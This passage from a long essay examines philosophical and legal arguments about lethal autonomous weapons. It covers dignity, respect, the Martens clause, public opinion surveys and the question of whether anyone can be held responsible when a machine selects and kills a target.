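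In later papers Heyns put more weight on the victim's position. He argued that the target becomes ones and zeros in the weapon's sights and cannot appeal to the humanity of whoever is about to kill him. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, quoted in Symons's *Banning killer robots*, similarly objects that algorithms would turn human lives into numerical values and so reduce people, soldiers as well as civilians, to objects. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, calls this "digital dehumanisation" in *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* and cites it as a reason to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

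The rifleman does differ from the munition. If the corporal notices him in time, he can drop the bombs and raise his hands, and the rifleman is then forbidden to shoot him. The rifleman can also spare him when no rule requires it. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described holding his fire because an enemy soldier was running half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support* makes the general point that people who feel mercy can choose not to kill even when killing would be permissible. Engineers might teach a munition to recognise raised hands, but it is much harder to imagine them writing a specification that would cover a case like Orwell's.

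A soldier under artillery fire, like one targeted by a machine, has nobody to appeal to. The shell is in the air for perhaps half a minute, and nobody who could spare him knows he exists. If killing by machine is wrong because the victim cannot appeal to anyone, then gunners have been committing the same wrong for centuries.

The remaining difference is that the munition's software measured the corporal, classified him and attacked him on the basis of the result. It isn't obvious that this is more insulting than being hit by a shell that took no notice of him. The rifleman also works from a few cues, such as a uniform and the load on a man's back, though he can come to see more than the cues, as Orwell did. Heyns's account of what the corporal loses is therefore good when the machine replaces a rifleman but poor when it replaces a howitzer. Human soldiers can show mercy, but they can also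 act out of revenge or panic, or commit rape, and Heyns himself observed that robots do not.

### Deliberation that nobody can delegate

Heyns drew on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who starts from what makes a killing lawful rather than from the victim's position. Kahn quotes Asaro's conclusion, published in 2012, that we cannot accept "an automated system making the decision to take a human life". Roughly, Asaro argues that the right to life forbids arbitrary killing, and that a killing is arbitrary unless someone with the authority to order it has considered whether the reasons for it really apply. He holds that only a responsible human being can do this, because the law of war leaves a great deal to interpretation and considering the reasons therefore takes more than applying a rule. On this view, a killing decided by a machine is arbitrary even if the machine produces the correct answer.

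Asaro compares this with a court. A program might reach the same verdicts as a good judge, more quickly and consistently, but the defendant would lose the chance to have another person hear why the rule should not apply to him. Asaro considers that chance part of justice. Heyns made similar comparisons in his report. He noted that machines already help to judge line calls in sport, but societies have not let them decide court cases, and legal systems are reluctant even to try people in their absence.

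Asaro does allow commanders to delegate. A general hands authority down to a sergeant, who can answer for what he does with it. A munition cannot answer for anything, so the officer has nobody to hand the authority to. (Whether the officer can then fairly take the blame is a separate dispute.)

The rifleman clearly considers the corporal before shooting. The artillery commander considers him less fully. He weighs the report, asks who else might be on the track, and decides that stopping the supplies is worth the shells, which then land roughly when and where he intended. The officer with the munition may think just as hard about a larger area and a longer period, but leaves the software to decide whether any attack happens. Asaro requires a considered human decision about the lives at stake in each use of force. By that standard, the commander began the use of force himself, while the officer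 left that to the software.

The courtroom comparison doesn't fit soldiers well, because a court has to find out what a defendant did, and soldiers aren't accused of anything. The law lets enemy forces kill a soldier without a hearing because he belongs to an armed force, even if he is asleep or is a conscript who has never fired a shot.

Asaro can reply that someone must still judge that this man is a soldier, that he isn't surrendering, and that he isn't too badly wounded to fight. These judgments are about an individual, and they can be very difficult. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, describes an unconscious soldier whom a computer may be unable to tell from one lying in ambush. Heyns's example is a civilian holding a large piece of metal. Asaro's argument is most persuasive in such cases, but there it is hard to separate from a worry about accuracy. There is very little left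 for anyone to deliberate about when a uniformed man is carrying mortar bombs on an empty track.

The same standard rules out some decisions that people make. Asaro thinks that someone who approves a stream of targets without the time or information to judge them may be no better than an automaton. His argument therefore also applies to software that generates target lists.

### Respect between enemies

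Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, tries to explain how killing someone could be compatible with respecting him. He draws on Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1972 that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject". It must express an attitude to the person himself, not just to his situation, and he must in principle be able to recognise that attitude. On this view, enemies can remain in a relationship even while they try to kill each other. A rifleman who shoots a corporal as an enemy soldier, having first asked whether he is a soldier, acknowledges that the corporal might have been someone with a right to be left alone.

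When a machine makes the selection, Sparrow writes, that relationship seems to be missing, since in a sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die. Many defences of a ban stop there, but Sparrow then attacks his own argument. Unless the machine is a moral agent, he says, it makes more sense to call it a tool that an officer uses to kill people, and then the relationship is between the officer and the corporal. The officer doesn't know who the corporal is, but a crew that fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know who is there either. A mine kills whoever steps on it, so when a soldier lays one, it may not yet be settled who the victim will be. If attackers can still respect the people they kill in those cases, the munition's software doesn't obviously prevent the officer from respecting the corporal.

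Sparrow hesitates to accept that an autonomous weapon merely carries out what the officer had in mind, because this becomes harder to believe the more manufacturers praise the weapon's ability to make complex decisions by itself. He also notes that comparing robots to mines could make people think worse of mines instead of better of robots.

Sparrow's final position is that using such a weapon expresses disrespect for the person it kills. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no pain, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for him. What counts as mutilation varies between societies and over time, while the duty to respect the dead hardly changes. Sparrow thinks that sending a robot to kill someone works the same way. Most people today see it as treating the victim like vermin, so an officer who does it expresses disrespect, whatever the officer privately feels. On this account, the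 shell and the munition differ because people regard them differently. Soldiers have long accepted artillery as a way for enemies to kill each other, but they have not accepted machines that hunt people.

Some defenders of autonomous weapons say that a Hellfire missile causes the same death whether it comes from a crewed helicopter, a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous one. Sparrow answers that if an officer uses an autonomous system to kill, the whole system is the weapon and the missile is only part of it.

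Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied in the same journal, in an article also called *Robots and Respect* (2016). They argue that the difference between autonomous weapons and the weapons armies already accept is illusory and cannot support a moral distinction. They also argue, against Sparrow, that an ordinary understanding of respect allows an army to send machines anywhere it may send soldiers, if it could expect to kill fewer civilians by doing so.

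Sparrow admits that an argument from convention is much weaker than critics of these weapons might like, because conventions change. In 1139 a Church council condemned the use of crossbows against Christians, but within a few generations few people thought the crossbow especially disgraceful. If people come to regard munitions that hunt for their targets as they now regard cruise missiles, then on Sparrow's account the disrespect will disappear, even though the weapons will kill in the same way as before. He replies that people once thought chemical weapons legitimate too, and now see the ban as recognising something that was always true. That may be how a successful ban looks afterwards, but it doesn't help anyone judge beforehand whether autonomous weapons are more like mustard gas or the crossbow.

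### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and Jenkins had themselves raised objections to autonomous weapons a year earlier, with Bradley Strawser. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains the first, which it calls the anti-codifiability objection. It holds that fighting permissibly takes moral judgement, which nobody can reduce to a list of rules, and that a computer can only follow rules, so no computer can fight permissibly. The premise that computers can only follow rules is less plausible now, because a modern neural network learns from examples and nobody writes down the rules it ends up with. It might reproduce judgements that no philosopher could codify, although that wouldn't show that it understood them.

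Their other objection applies even to a machine that always makes the right decision. A sociopathic soldier might obey his orders and kill only lawful targets, even though the considerations that make a killing permissible mean nothing to him. A racist might enlist in order to kill people of a particular race, but shoot only those who are lawful targets. Most people would be disturbed by an army that recruited such men on purpose, even if its record in the field were perfect. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that this is because killing is fully right only when the killer acts for the right reasons, an idea close to the old just war requirement of right intention. An autonomous weapon cannot act for any reasons, so an army that adopts such weapons is doing something similar to recruiting the sociopath on purpose.

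The rifleman might shoot the corporal because those mortar bombs would otherwise kill people in his own unit, and the artillery commander has a similar reason for the shelling. The munition, however, dives because a number in its software passed a threshold.

A shell, though, falls because of gravity, and nobody objects that it lacks reasons. The three philosophers therefore need a sense in which the munition chooses its victim and the shell doesn't. They accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be open to a moral objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine, because only the new mine would choose whom to kill. They would still count it as an improvement, since ordinary mines kill civilians indiscriminately. These views are consistent because their objection is *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against using the weapon but other considerations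 can outweigh it. They do not claim that it justifies an absolute prohibition.

Lim (2019) doubts that anyone has found a morally important difference between human killers and machines. He argues that critics beg the question if they just assert that autonomous weapons threaten dignity, and that they need independent evidence of such a difference. He gives at least four reasons why the capacity for emotion cannot be that difference. Months of fighting leave many ordinary soldiers numb, which is awkward for the comparison with the sociopath. If a numb soldier shoots the corporal and feels nothing, few people would say that he wronged the corporal. Much of what disturbs us about the sociopath may be the risk of what he would do with prisoners.

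### What soldiers have agreed to

Purves and Jenkins later made a different argument with Michael Skerker. They begin from the equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides of a war have the same permission to kill each other, whichever side is in the right. This doctrine can be explained as a tacit contract in which soldiers give up the right not to be attacked directly and in return gain permission to attack enemies who have done the same. They argue that soldiers give up this right only to other human beings, and that an artificial agent cannot hold the permission because it cannot understand what enemy soldiers have given up.

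This account explains most clearly why the munition differs from the shell. The corporal waived his right with respect to the rifleman and the gun crew, who are parties to the same bargain, and the shell is only something the crew uses. He never waived it with respect to a machine. The account also explains why nobody objects when a ship's gun destroys an incoming missile, since a missile has no rights to waive.

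But this contract is unwritten, and conscripts did not choose to enter it, so philosophers have to infer its terms from what soldiers would reasonably accept. A soldier might reasonably prefer an enemy munition that recognises surrender to an artillery barrage that cannot. If enough soldiers felt that way, it would be hard to maintain that their tacit agreement excluded machines. The officer who launched the munition is also a human party to the agreement, and may claim to be personally using its permission to kill, just as a gunner does.

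### The officer who launched it

The arguments from respect, right reasons and the soldiers' contract all depend on whether the software's selection comes between the officer and the corporal or is just part of how the officer's weapon works. Asaro's argument also depends on this, but indirectly, because he has to explain why the officer's deliberation at launch doesn't count as deliberation about the corporal.

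As with the Holy See's argument, much depends on how large an area the munition searches and for how long. If scouts have just watched the corporal walk onto the track, and the munition searches that stretch of ground for two minutes, the software only does the aiming. If the officer instead lets the munition search a whole province for a week, nobody has thought about the corporal, the track, or what his death would achieve on the afternoon it happens. It then seems strained to say that the officer decided to kill him, and natural to say that the machine's selection determined his death.

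If that is right, the dignity argument counts much more strongly against broad searches than narrow ones. It supports the limits on area, duration and type of target in the expert group's text. It gives less support to a flat ban on machines that attack people, which is what campaigners and the Red Cross want. The ICRC recommended in August 2026 that a treaty prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". The same month, Stop Killer Robots complained in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that the expert group had not addressed anti-personnel systems at all. A flat ban might still be the better rule, since armies would stretch any permitted area and a simple prohibition is easier to explain to a conscript. Those would be practical reasons for a ban, and they would not show that the two-minute munition violated anyone's dignity.

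Some opponents of autonomous weapons respond to the comparison with older weapons by arguing that those weapons violate dignity too. Heyns wrote that machines' lack of morality and mortality was among the reasons why states banned landmines. A few pages later in the same report, he traces the Mine Ban Treaty to the duty not to use weapons with indiscriminate effects, which is the more usual explanation. Mines maim farmers and children for decades after a war, and the campaign against them would probably have succeeded even if nobody had mentioned dignity. The argument is even harder to extend to artillery, because few governments would sign a treaty whose reasoning made most of their own arsenal immoral.

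An essay in The Strategy Bridge argues that if it is wrong to treat people as mere means, it seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them. It adds that people preserve respect to the extent that they still make the decision to kill, or act on software's advice. This gives too much credit to an officer who accepts every name on a list the software produces.

### The same death

In all three stories the corporal dies, his family loses him, and he may never learn what hit him. It is fair to ask what further harm the munition could have done him.

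Defenders of the dignity argument reply that we can wrong people without leaving them any worse off. If a court convicts one man after a trial, and an official convicts another of the same crime by tossing a coin, most people would say that the official wronged the second man, even though both are guilty and serve the same sentence in the same prison. The duty to respect the dead suggests something similar. These cases show that how a decision is made can matter apart from its result, but not that a machine's way of deciding is bad. The coin toss is offensive because it is random, whereas the munition attacked the corporal, who was a soldier, because he resembled one.

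The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher objected in 2016 that people stretch the word "dignity" to cover almost anything they find repellent, which weakens it where it is needed most. He pointed out that it makes little difference to people underneath a bomber whether there is a pilot in it. Sharkey (2018), a robotics researcher and critic of autonomous weapons, examined the different meanings of dignity and found that autonomous weapons may offend against it in several ways, but so do other weapons and technologies. She advises opponents to use the dignity argument only alongside others.

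A vague concept can still be usable. The Geneva Conventions forbid "outrages upon personal dignity" without defining dignity, and courts have managed to apply the phrase because everyone recognises the central cases, such as guards who strip and parade their prisoners. The corporal's death is not close to a central case, because nobody humiliated him.

Kahn wants to keep the word "dignity" and give it a test. He proposes that an attack in a just war shows basic respect for dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from others, does not intentionally harm non-combatants, and keeps accidental harm to them as low as possible. A machine passes if it behaves as a responsible soldier would. He calls this position "Restrictionism", in contrast to Asaro's "Prohibitionism". By this test, the munition respected the corporal's dignity. The test is clear, but it makes respecting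 dignity nearly the same as obeying the law of war. Heyns had asked whether a lawful killing could still violate dignity, and Kahn's definition almost rules that out from the start.

*Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), by Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as those they kill. Authorisation from above and the routine of a system already make killing easier for those who take part, and in their view autonomy amplifies both until moral restraint erodes. This argument doesn't have to explain what extra thing the corporal lost. Because it is about what happens to armies over time, evidence could also count for or against it, which is impossible with Heyns's claim.

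### If machines killed fewer people

Suppose there is a village beside the orchard, and that shelling the supply route for a month would kill forty villagers, while autonomous munitions would stop the same traffic and kill ten. The question is whether dignity could be a reason to keep shelling. Whether real machines would do so well is a separate question about accuracy.

Heyns would have to say that the army may not use the munitions, since he called the wrong of machine killing an overriding consideration. Asaro would try to avoid the choice. He says that if software can tell soldiers from villagers better than troops can, it should advise the troops, and a person should still decide. That is a good answer when there is time and a working radio link, but it fails when jamming has cut the link or an attack leaves only seconds, which are the conditions for which armies most want autonomy.

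Sparrow questions whether killing fewer civilians than the alternative is enough to justify a way of fighting. He suggests that the standard should perhaps be perfection where innocent lives are at stake. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. Sparrow also rejects the argument that the people at risk consent to the less destructive option. Some writers have reported that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army because the army was more destructive. Sparrow replies that people who must choose between two ways of being put at risk have been coerced, so their choice does not justify either.

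He is right that the villagers' preference isn't free consent, but it is still evidence about what they have most reason to want. The thirty people whom the munitions would spare also have dignity, and it would be very hard to explain to their families that they died so that a human could make the decision to kill enemy soldiers. An absolutist might answer that killing someone disrespectfully is worse than failing to save someone. That distinction doesn't help here, because the army that refuses the munitions kills the thirty itself, with its own guns, knowing roughly how many will die.

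The absolute version of the dignity argument therefore looks untenable when the difference in lives lost is large. The *pro tanto* version of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser easily withstands this objection, but it makes the verdict depend on numbers that nobody yet has. Opponents still have one strong reply, that shelling may not have been the alternative. Often an army could have used a remotely piloted drone and kept a person's judgement, or not attacked the traffic. Heyns argued about unmanned weapons generally that where the public would not support sending troops, the real alternative may be to use no force.

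### The Martens clause

The legal basis for the dignity argument is the Martens clause, the treaty rule on humanity and public conscience that the Holy See also cites. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899, proposed it when governments could not agree how to treat civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. States have repeated it in many treaties since, including in the preamble to the CCW.

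Opponents of autonomous weapons base a legal argument on the Martens Clause. No treaty specifically covers these weapons, but the clause forbids inferring from this that they are lawful. Opponents argue that killing by machine offends against humanity, for the reasons Heyns and others give, and that the public finds it abhorrent. They conclude that the weapons are already unlawful, or at least that states have a legal reason to prohibit them. In his report, Heyns relied on both parts of the clause, humanity and public conscience, and read it as prohibiting weapons that run counter to public conscience.

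Lawyers disagree about the legal force of the Martens Clause. On the cautious reading, it confirms that customary law still applies where no treaty does. On a middle reading, it guides the interpretation of unclear rules. Only the boldest reading holds that public conscience alone can make a weapon unlawful. The International Court of Justice considered the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons and called it an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. Yet the judges could not say whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake. Few weapons have aroused more public horror, so the precedent gives little reason to expect that horror at autonomous weapons will persuade a court to rule them unlawful. The clause may be more useful in negotiations, where diplomats can cite it as a reason to write a new rule.

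UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", but repugnance does not by itself show that something is wrong or that the law should forbid it. People have found many harmless things repugnant, including marriages between people of different races, and have felt nothing about some terrible ones. The Martens Clause refers to conscience, though, which suggests a considered judgement that would survive argument and better information. Surveys can partly test whether the public's opposition to autonomous weapons is a judgement of that kind.

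### What people tell pollsters

Most people say they oppose autonomous weapons when asked a plain question. The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2013 and found 55% opposed, most of them strongly. The polling company Ipsos has run larger surveys for the campaign against killer robots. It told respondents that the weapons could select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike present-day drones, and asked how they felt about their use in war. In 2017, 56% of respondents in 23 countries were opposed. In December 2018, 61% of nearly 19,000 respondents in 26 countries were opposed and 22% were in favour. A poll in 28 countries two years later also found 61% opposed.

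The 2018 survey also asked opponents for their reasons. Two-thirds agreed that the weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54% agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable. This is weaker support for the dignity argument than it seems, because respondents chose from reasons Ipsos supplied and could agree with a statement about a moral line without giving anything up. The question also didn't mention that the weapons might have advantages, or that an enemy might already be building them.

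Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, tested how circumstances affect public support for autonomous weapons in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). He ran two survey experiments in the United States, giving different groups different descriptions of the situation. People were significantly more supportive of developing the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that researchers should be modest in claiming to know what the public thinks about a technology it has never seen.

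In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), the Czech researchers Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka used an experiment with a large sample of Americans to compare three possible sources of opposition to autonomous weapons: fear of accidents, doubt about who would be responsible, and the belief that killing by machine is undignified. Attitudes depended heavily on whether people thought the machine was more or less prone to error than a weapon with a human operator. The researchers found only limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons.

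These results weaken the Martens argument more than the polls support it, at least for the United States. If many people drop their opposition when they learn that a machine makes fewer mistakes, then the mistakes were what troubled their conscience. Stop Killer Robots wrote in August 2026 that "public alarm is growing", but its paper cites no survey. Reports of real autonomous attacks may well have changed opinion in either direction since these experiments.

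Sparrow can still defend part of his position. Someone might think it disrespectful to send a machine to kill the corporal but still approve of doing so to save a village or a platoon, much as someone who lies to protect a friend can still believe that lying is wrong. Asking people only whether the army should use the weapon therefore doesn't show whether they think using it is disrespectful. To learn that, a pollster would have to describe a machine more accurate than any soldier, ask people whether they approve of using it, and then ask those who do whether they think using it wronged the man it killed.

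## Whether anyone can be held responsible

Investigators can ask a soldier who shoots a civilian what he saw and why he fired, but they cannot question an autonomous weapon. The people who built, bought and launched it can each truthfully say they never chose the victim. A responsibility gap is a wrongful death for which no person can fairly be blamed, because a machine made the choice. According to Anews, the UN human rights office raised concerns about accountability before the November 2026 review conference.

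Suppose a major wants to stop the trucks that supply an enemy brigade. She launches a loitering munition whose target profile is the heat signature and outline of one model of army truck, and lets it search twenty square kilometres of farmland for an hour. According to intelligence reports, the civilians left two days ago. The manufacturer has told her army that about 2% of the vehicles the munition attacked in trials were not military. That afternoon a couple and their two children are driving away from the fighting in an old truck of the same model, which the enemy army had sold as surplus. The munition, working as designed, detects a match, dives and kills all four.

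### Programmer, commander, machine

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes the best-known argument that nobody could be held responsible for deaths when a machine decides to kill. The argument has five steps.

1. An army may use a way of fighting only if people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, its programmers are not responsible.
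3. The commander who sent it is not responsible either.
4. Nobody can hold the machine responsible.
5. Therefore an army may not use autonomous weapons.

Sparrow defends step 1 partly by appeal to respect. He argues that an army owes the people it kills someone who answers for their deaths, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. His practical reason is that courts cannot enforce the rules of war if they cannot find out who broke them. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically have this result.

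The programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyer about the weapon's limits, because the buyer then took on the risk. If the weapon also learns from experience, it may do things they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies would rather hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery officer's shells miss. Sparrow thinks this is fair as long as the weapon is merely unpredictable. But if the weapon chooses its own targets, the commander's orders no longer determine what it does, and a court would be punishing her for decisions she did not control.

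Sparrow argues that the machine itself cannot be punished, because punishment has to make the offender suffer, in a way that would move us to pity if the offender turned out to be innocent. Destroying a robot would not make it suffer. A robot that could suffer in this way would count as a moral person, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would still put a person at risk. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the whole argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

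Sparrow compares machines in this middle position to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control but understand too little to deserve punishment. Simpson and Müller (2016) reject the comparison in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*. They say nobody doubts that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adults who helped him are responsible for killings by the children the group abducted and armed in Uganda. These adults are responsible because giving a deadly task to someone unfit for it is itself wrong. That seems right, and it applies equally to an officer who launches a weapon whose behavior nobody can predict.

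Sparrow's argument may not apply to the case of the family in the truck. He writes that the autonomous weapons of his day were still analogous to other long-range weapons that can go astray, and the major's munition only compares shapes with a fixed profile. By his reasoning, she is responsible for it as a gunner is responsible for a shell. His conclusion applies to weapons that revise their own aims in the field, and armies could avoid using such weapons by disabling any learning during an operation. Even if the major is responsible, that does not settle what she is responsible for or whether she did anything wrong.

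### Blame, guilt and liability

Moral blame depends on what someone knew or should have known, and on what else they could have done. The major read the reports and limited the search, so it is hard to blame her. It would be easy if a sergeant had told her that evacuees were still using the road. Someone involved earlier may be at fault, such as an analyst who helped write the target profile, knew that farmers drove the same truck, and said nothing.

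Criminal guilt requires more than ordinary carelessness. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks at civilians, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough. The major intended to destroy army trucks and had good reason to think only army trucks were there, so a court should acquit her. The engineers intended no attack on civilians either. If the major had ignored the sergeant's warning, a prosecutor could argue that she was reckless.

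In criminal law, command responsibility makes a superior guilty of subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires a crime by someone under her command, and a munition cannot commit one, so a prosecutor cannot use it against the major. A prosecutor could use it against a colonel who knew that his officers were launching munitions recklessly and did nothing to stop them.

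Armed forces also use the phrase in a broader sense. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision. The navy relieves her of command anyway, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act safely without her. An army could treat the major the same way, which would end her career without proving that she committed a crime.

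A state can be held responsible even when no individual is guilty. It is responsible for what its armed forces do and owes reparation when they break international law. If the major failed to take a feasible precaution, her state broke the law even if no court could convict her. If she took every feasible precaution, many lawyers would say nobody broke the law, because the law allows for honest and reasonable mistakes about targets. On that view, her government could offer the relatives money as a gesture but would not owe them any.

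On the facts as given, nobody is criminally guilty or bears command responsibility, and probably nobody is morally to blame and no state is responsible either. But a careful pilot who bombed the same truck might also escape all four kinds of responsibility, so this does not yet prove that autonomy caused the gap. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) uses this comparison to define a responsibility gap, which exists only if nobody is responsible for what a machine did but a person who had done the same thing would have been.

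The result then depends on which person we imagine. A soldier watching the road through binoculars might have seen the children and held his fire. A soldier who saw only a warm shape on a screen and fired without trying to learn more would deserve blame. People designed the munition to attack on evidence that thin every time. Somebody decided that a heat shape and an outline were enough to justify killing whoever was inside, and the search for a responsible person should start with that decision.

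### Answering for the risk

Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control, and argues that the commander has enough. On his test, she controls an outcome if it would follow in every relevantly similar situation where she gave the order and in none where she didn't. By this test the major didn't control the family's death, because on a slightly different afternoon the munition would have hit another truck or found nothing. She did control a broader outcome, in which the munition searches the area and attacks some vehicle or none, with a risk that the vehicle is civilian.

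In one of Himmelreich's examples, a killer operates a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. In another, the head of a mountain rescue service sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger both die. She meant well and may have judged the risk correctly, but she still has to explain her decision and perhaps apologise. Himmelreich calls this being answerable, and a person can be answerable without being blameworthy.

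This refutes the claim that a machine's choice leaves nobody who owes the family's relatives an explanation, because the major owes them one. But she has to explain why she took the risk, and a good explanation may leave them with nobody to blame. Control over "some vehicle or none" is also little more than control over the launch, which anyone who sends any weapon anywhere has, so how far she is responsible depends mainly on what she could foresee. Himmelreich replies that mistakes are foreseeable, since no weapon is perfect and armies test weapons before using them. But a commander can know that something may go wrong without knowing that local farmers drive surplus army trucks. He leaves open when a commander is also blameworthy, and how improbable an outcome can be and still count as part of the risk she took.

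Simpson and Müller treat the weapon as an engineered product, like a bridge. If the bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If someone drives a seven-ton truck over a bridge with a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. But if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps the bridge away, perhaps nobody is, because the money needed to make it strong enough would have done more good elsewhere. They use "tolerance level" to mean the reliability a product must achieve.

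For an autonomous weapon, public authorities would set the acceptable level of risk, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the approved conditions of use. Anyone who failed in their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If they all did their part, some civilians might still die without anyone being blameworthy. Simpson and Müller accept this gap in responsibility provided that civilians face less risk than they would from an army of human soldiers, and that the risk is as low as the technology allows.

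Simpson and Müller are right that a blameless death is not enough to condemn a technology, since bridges and medicines cause such deaths too. Their comparison is weaker on who sets the standard. A bridge inspector usually serves the people who will drive over the bridge, but the authority that approves the major's munition serves her country, not the family's. The family also has no way to learn whether the weapon met the standard. Simpson and Müller use a malaria drug to show that one bad outcome isn't enough to judge whether a product is reliable, because that depends on how everyone else who took it fared. Likewise, one family's death isn't enough to determine whether the munition hits two civilian vehicles in a hundred or ten in a hundred. That would take the complete record of its attacks, which is held by the army that launched them.

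### Only people, or too many people

In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), the philosopher Michael Robillard argues that the whole idea of a responsibility gap is confused, because a weapon either is a moral agent or isn't. If it is, it bears responsibility itself, and people may be wronging it by making it fight. If it isn't, it carries out decisions that people have already made, and each of them is responsible according to what they knew and could have done differently. Harm that nobody could have foreseen is an accident, like any other equipment failure. He compares the software to an office full of workers following the same procedures, and says the difference between the two has no moral importance.

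This fits the major's munition well. Analysts wrote its profile, officials accepted its error rate, and the major chose where and when to use it. Robillard also makes the good practical point that talk of a gap may encourage these people to stop examining their own part in a death.

A reader who commented on his article replied that a practical gap could remain even if there is no gap in principle. So many people can be involved between the first design and the attack that nobody can tell how much each contributed, or whether to judge them individually or together. The major relied on the intelligence report, its writers relied on old photographs, and the procurement office relied on trials held where nobody drove surplus trucks, so each has a partial excuse. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the chain of command can solve this, because a military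 hierarchy already divides responsibility between levels and can include the weapon's makers and civilian superiors. That may work, but only if somebody recorded who decided what.

### Volunteering to take the blame

According to Chomanski's summary in *A Moral Bind?* (2023), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an army may use an autonomous weapon only if a human being has accepted responsibility in advance for whatever it does that nobody could have foreseen. They call this a moral gambit, because the person hopes that nothing unforeseen happens and agrees to take the blame if something does. The person must know the risks and choose freely, so an army cannot impose the gambit or make it a duty that comes with a rank.

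The proposal's two authors oppose lethal autonomous weapons, although it is sometimes grouped with the defences of autonomous weapons. They allow the gambit only for weapons whose purpose is not to kill or permanently injure people, because they hold that nobody may gamble with other people's lives. For a munition sent against trucks with drivers in them, they therefore reach the same conclusion as Sparrow, but for a different reason.

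Even for permitted weapons, a person can accept blame without deserving it. If a major signs a form taking responsibility for a weapon and it then kills a family through nobody's fault, the relatives have someone to blame, but signing did not make her a wrongdoer. Armies also can't be relied on to give officers a free choice, since one who refuses to sign may lose her next promotion to someone who did.

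### The operator who could not intervene

All these replies try to find somebody responsible, but they also create a danger that institutions will pick the wrong person. For example, a corporal might be watching a map on which the munition appears as a dot, with a button to abort the attack. If the dot turned red four seconds before impact, an inquiry could truthfully report that a human was supervising and failed to press the button, even though the corporal had only those four seconds to react.

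The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car built to collapse in a crash. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the people who designed it. Filler describes the same pattern in armed forces, where operators with no practical ability to intervene carry the liability. Senior leaders, meanwhile, can say they lacked knowledge or control, which he calls "moral car washing".

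Many people can contribute to a single decision to fire, as an accident in 2003 shows. An American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The battery's operators had very little time to decide. The British inquiry listed the system's classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the operators' training among the contributing factors, and other people had settled all three beforehand.

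Sparrow anticipated part of this problem when he argued that even if a person, such as a fighter pilot, makes the final decision, it is unclear whether we can blame him if he had to rely on a computer that misidentified the target. Requiring a human to approve every strike could therefore make the unfairness worse by ensuring there is always a junior person to accuse. Blame should depend on how much time, information and authority someone had, and the corporal had almost none.

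### What governments want the rules to say

The United States denies that autonomous weapons leave a gap in the law. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy, sets out the US view that accountability stays with commanders, operators, and those who design or approve a system. Existing law already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precaution. US policy, first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels" of human judgement, which vary with the weapon and the mission. This position also suits the United States because it does not want a treaty to restrict its forces.

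At the expert group's meeting in March 2026, the American delegation rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The major acted in good faith, but so would an officer who sincerely trusted a bad weapon. Care also requires an officer to find out what else looks like an army truck. The major had control only if she could actually have limited or prevented the deaths, however honest and careful she was.

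The Lieber Institute analysis questions whether flexible standards survive a long war. It cites accounts of Lavender, Israeli software that listed tens of thousands of people in Gaza as potential targets. Operators reportedly often spent about twenty seconds on each person before authorising a strike. Under the American view, those operators are accountable, but if the accounts are accurate, they had no time to form the judgement they would have to answer for.

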